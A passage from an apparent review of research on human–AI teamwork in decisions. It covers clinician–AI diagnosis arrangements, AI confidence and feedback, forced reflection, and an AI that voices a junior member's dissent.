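| Showing the AI's track record | Comparison between studies | Needs prompt, reliable answers |
| Best case for both sides | Inference | Can hide which side is stronger |
| Forced reflection | Experiment on over-reliance | Time, and people dislike it |
| Naming the expert for each topic | Experiment in human groups; inference for mixed teams | People may generalise from one topic to another |
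| AI support for a dissenting minority | Experiment on group climate, not accuracy | The dissenter may feel less safe |

### Asking people first, or keeping them apart from the AI

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025, *Five Degrees of Separation*) compared five ways of combining clinicians and AI. They used the same four kinds of diagnosis as Campagner and colleagues, and probably some of the same data, so the two papers are not independent evidence. In the least familiar arrangement, which they call displacement, one clinician reads the case without seeing the AI's answer. If the clinician and the AI agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second clinician reads the case without being told about the disagreement, and her answer is final.

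| Arrangement | Knee MRI | ECG | Spine X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Clinician sees the AI's answer with the case | 84% | 82% | – | – |
| Clinician answers first, then sees the AI's answer | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Second clinician settles disagreements | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

Having people answer before they see the AI's answer lowered accuracy in the two studies that allow a comparison, from 84% to 77% for MRI and from 82% to 66% for ECGs, although it is meant to keep people from anchoring on the AI's answer. In the ECG study, the researchers randomly assigned people to answer first or see the AI's answer first, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain the result. In the MRI study, the same radiologists did both, but on different scans, which may not have been equally hard. People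 who have committed to an answer may defend it against good advice as well as bad, which would fit the MRI radiologists' strong tendency to reject the AI's right answers.

Answering first does not necessarily make people stubborn, though. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. On some questions, each human team agreed on an answer, saw two AI agents' suggestions and reasons, and then gave a final answer. The paper reports that teams missed correct AI suggestions in 3.7% of opportunities and abandoned correct answers for wrong suggestions in 1.5%. People and AI together did better than either alone, and in 5.5% of cases they reached a correct answer that neither had at first.

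This success is partly due to the questions, which the organisers commissioned so that people and AI would have different strengths. The tournaments also don't show that answering first helped, because they had no teams that saw the AI's suggestions first. When one of the two AI agents repeated the team's wrong answer, the team ignored the other agent's right answer about 60% of the time.

A team still needs some first answers, given before people see the AI's, to calculate the reliance rates. It could ask for them on a random tenth of its cases and show the AI's answer at once on the rest. This suggestion is an inference, and people may treat advice differently when they have already answered, which would make the audit less accurate for the other cases.

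Settling disagreements with a second clinician was the most accurate arrangement in three of the four studies, although its lead for X-rays was too small to mean much. The researchers simulated this arrangement by drawing from the first answers that clinicians had recorded, so no clinician worked this way. They called the MRI and endoscopy results statistically significant, but calculated the margin of error from the number of simulated runs, which they could increase at will. That margin doesn't reflect how much the results would change with other clinicians or cases.

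The arrangement amounts to a majority vote among two clinicians and the AI. If clinicians are right with probability *H*, the AI with probability *A*, and all errors are independent, the final answer is right with probability

*HA* + (1 − *H*)*AH* + *H*(1 − *A*)*H*

The three terms cover three outcomes: the first clinician and the AI are both right; only the AI is right, and the second clinician sides with it; or only the first clinician is right, and the second sides with her. For the MRI figures, *H* = 0.76 and *A* = 0.80, which gives 87%, the same as the simulation. For endoscopy, the researchers' formula predicted 89% and the simulation gave 85%, perhaps because the clinicians and the AI tended to get the same cases wrong.

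The formula also shows when to avoid the arrangement. Two clinicians who agree can outvote the AI, which helps only if their shared answer is more reliable than the AI's. With clinicians who are right 76% of the time, the vote beats the AI alone if the AI is right less than about 91% of the time. With the ECG readers, who were right 54% of the time, the limit is about 58%. Their AI was right 70% of the time, so the vote did worse than the AI alone. As AI systems improve, more of them will exceed the limit for their teams, and those teams would do better to weight the votes by accuracy.

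The extra work is modest. In the MRI study, the clinician and the AI disagreed on 32% of scans, so getting a second reading whenever they disagreed would mean 132 readings for every 100 scans. Asking clinicians to answer before and after seeing the AI's advice would take 200 judgments for the same 100 scans, though the second answer is usually quick. In the chest-pain case, a second doctor might not be free. Even if one were, she would probably make the same mistake as the cardiologist if she read the same notes without the nurse's measurements.

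### Showing confidence and results

The AI's stated confidence helps people only if it is higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested this with several AIs that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how often their confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. A 10-point rise in that figure multiplied the odds that a person with AI would beat both the person alone and the AI alone by about 1.5. It also raised joint accuracy, relative to the better of the two alone, by about 2 percentage points. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall benefit from showing confidence, possibly because many of the AIs in those experiments were nearly as confident when wrong as when right.

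Teams need to check whether an AI's confidence is informative on the questions where they and the AI disagree. In the trivia tournaments, choosing between the human and AI answers by the AI's confidence was hardly better than guessing when the two disagreed. On one question, a team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team correctly answered nitrogen. One AI agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen with 87%. An AI's confidence can look informative across all questions because it is high on the easy ones, but people and AI seldom disagree about those.

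People can also learn from results. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that only 10 had conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. The combination of person and AI scored 0.12 standard deviations above the better of the two with such feedback and 0.17 below without it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero.

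The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations and feedback, people and AI together scored 0.30 above the better of the two alone, and with explanations but no feedback they scored 0.31 below. The researchers conclude that explanations help only when people can learn to check them. That would fit the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that long explanations raised people's confidence without helping them spot errors. But the 0.30 figure comes from just 24 comparisons and is uncertain. None of the studies randomly assigned who got feedback, so the difference may arise because tasks with quick feedback are easier to learn.

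Feedback is hard to get when outcomes are known only months later or only for some patients. If doctors scan only the patients they worry about, they will rarely find out about the dangerous cases that both they and the AI missed. Knowing each member's record may also not be enough, since equality bias persisted even in pairs who saw a running score.

### Arguments for both sides and forced reflection

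Herdagdelen and colleagues suggested that an agent could make the best case for each option instead of arguing for one. Their trial did not test this, so it remains an inference from the harm that one-sided advice can do.

The suggestion that an AI make a case for each option suits matters of judgment, such as whether to weight farms equally or by production, where the main danger is that an analyst never notices the choice. Seeing both cases would make the choice visible. On questions with a right answer, the same design could hide useful information. If an AI is right 80% of the time but presents both answers equally well, a user who can't judge the arguments can only guess. The AI would have to add how likely it thinks each answer is, and the user would again be relying on its confidence. A fair test would compare a one-sided case, a two-sided case and a bare recommendation, and count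 how often users switch to right answers and to wrong ones.

Forced reflection means making people stop and think before they can accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested designs in which people had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it or ask for it. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they saw the advice and an explanation immediately. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy effortful thinking gained the most. Hospital staff might click through such a design without thinking, especially when many patients are waiting.

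A pause also can't supply missing knowledge. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, most people who asked the AI about film trivia probably had little to reflect on. Forced reflection should help most when people have evidence they would otherwise overlook, as the junior doctor does if she has heard the nurse's readings but not yet thought about what they mean.

### Naming the expert for each topic

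In Stasser and colleagues' murder-mystery experiment, groups of people used more of their unshared clues when everyone knew who had extra information about which suspect. Announcing who knows what may also help a team that includes an AI, but this is an inference from groups of people. The emergency team, for example, could be told that the AI is strong on rare diagnoses but has not examined the patient, and that the nurse has.

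Some evidence suggests that people can adapt to an AI with uneven skills. *You Complete Me*, a short summary of online experiments on identifying objects, reports that people noticed where an AI assistant was and was not an expert within the same task, and adjusted how much they relied on it. In the trivia tournaments, teams chose their AI agents before each themed game and could restrict an agent by stopping it from answering certain questions on its own. They restricted agents more often on topics that were hard for AI, such as music and spatial reasoning, and an agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether they restricted it.

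People carry impressions of an AI from one task to another. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) had 611 people play farmers who predicted how much water two crops needed. People had a good rule of thumb for one crop but had to work out the other. They could leave either prediction to an AI. When the AI made systematic errors on the hard crop, people became less willing to use it for the easy one, where it still gave the best possible predictions. When it made errors on the easy crop, they relied on it more for the hard one. Neither change was reasonable, because how well the AI did on one crop didn't indicate how well it would do on the other.

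People may therefore not keep an AI's listed strengths and weaknesses separate. The list's wording can matter too. In the object experiments, people relied on the AI more when explanations used language that embraced its suggestion, and less when they used distancing language. A developer could use wording to steer people toward the AI's strong topics, or just to make them rely on it more.

A team that names an expert also has to decide how much weight to give her view. The teams of language models diluted their expert's ranking of the moon-survival items even when the expert was identified. A rule for who decides each topic would be clearer, but it would do more damage if the team had named the wrong expert.

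### An AI that supports a dissenting minority

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested whether an AI can help a junior person disagree with seniors. They randomly assigned roles to 96 people in 24 groups, each with three seniors and one junior. The groups discussed decisions such as whom to promote to team leader.

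In one version, after every eight messages, the AI wrote its own counterarguments to the emerging consensus, usually as questions. In the other, the junior could also privately send the AI an objection, which the AI reworded and posted as its own. The seniors could not tell which of the AI's messages came from the junior.

The AI's own counterarguments made the atmosphere more flexible and people more satisfied. Juniors participated more when the AI presented their objections as its own, but they felt less psychologically safe and less satisfied, although the researchers had expected the disguise to make them feel safer. A junior whose point is presented as the AI's gets no credit for it and can't easily defend it if the seniors dismiss it.

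The experiment measured how people experienced the discussion, not how well they decided. The closest evidence on accuracy comes from Yan and colleagues' survival task, where a contrarian agent improved people's answers but made them feel less safe. Lee and colleagues' AI may have improved the atmosphere because it asked questions instead of contradicting people outright. We don't know whether this gentler approach would also improve answers.

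Relaying a message without its source also removes information the group needs to judge it. In the chest-pain case, the team can easily dismiss "has anyone considered a tear in the aorta?" if it seems to come from a chatbot, but will take it far more seriously if they know it comes from the nurse who examined the patient.
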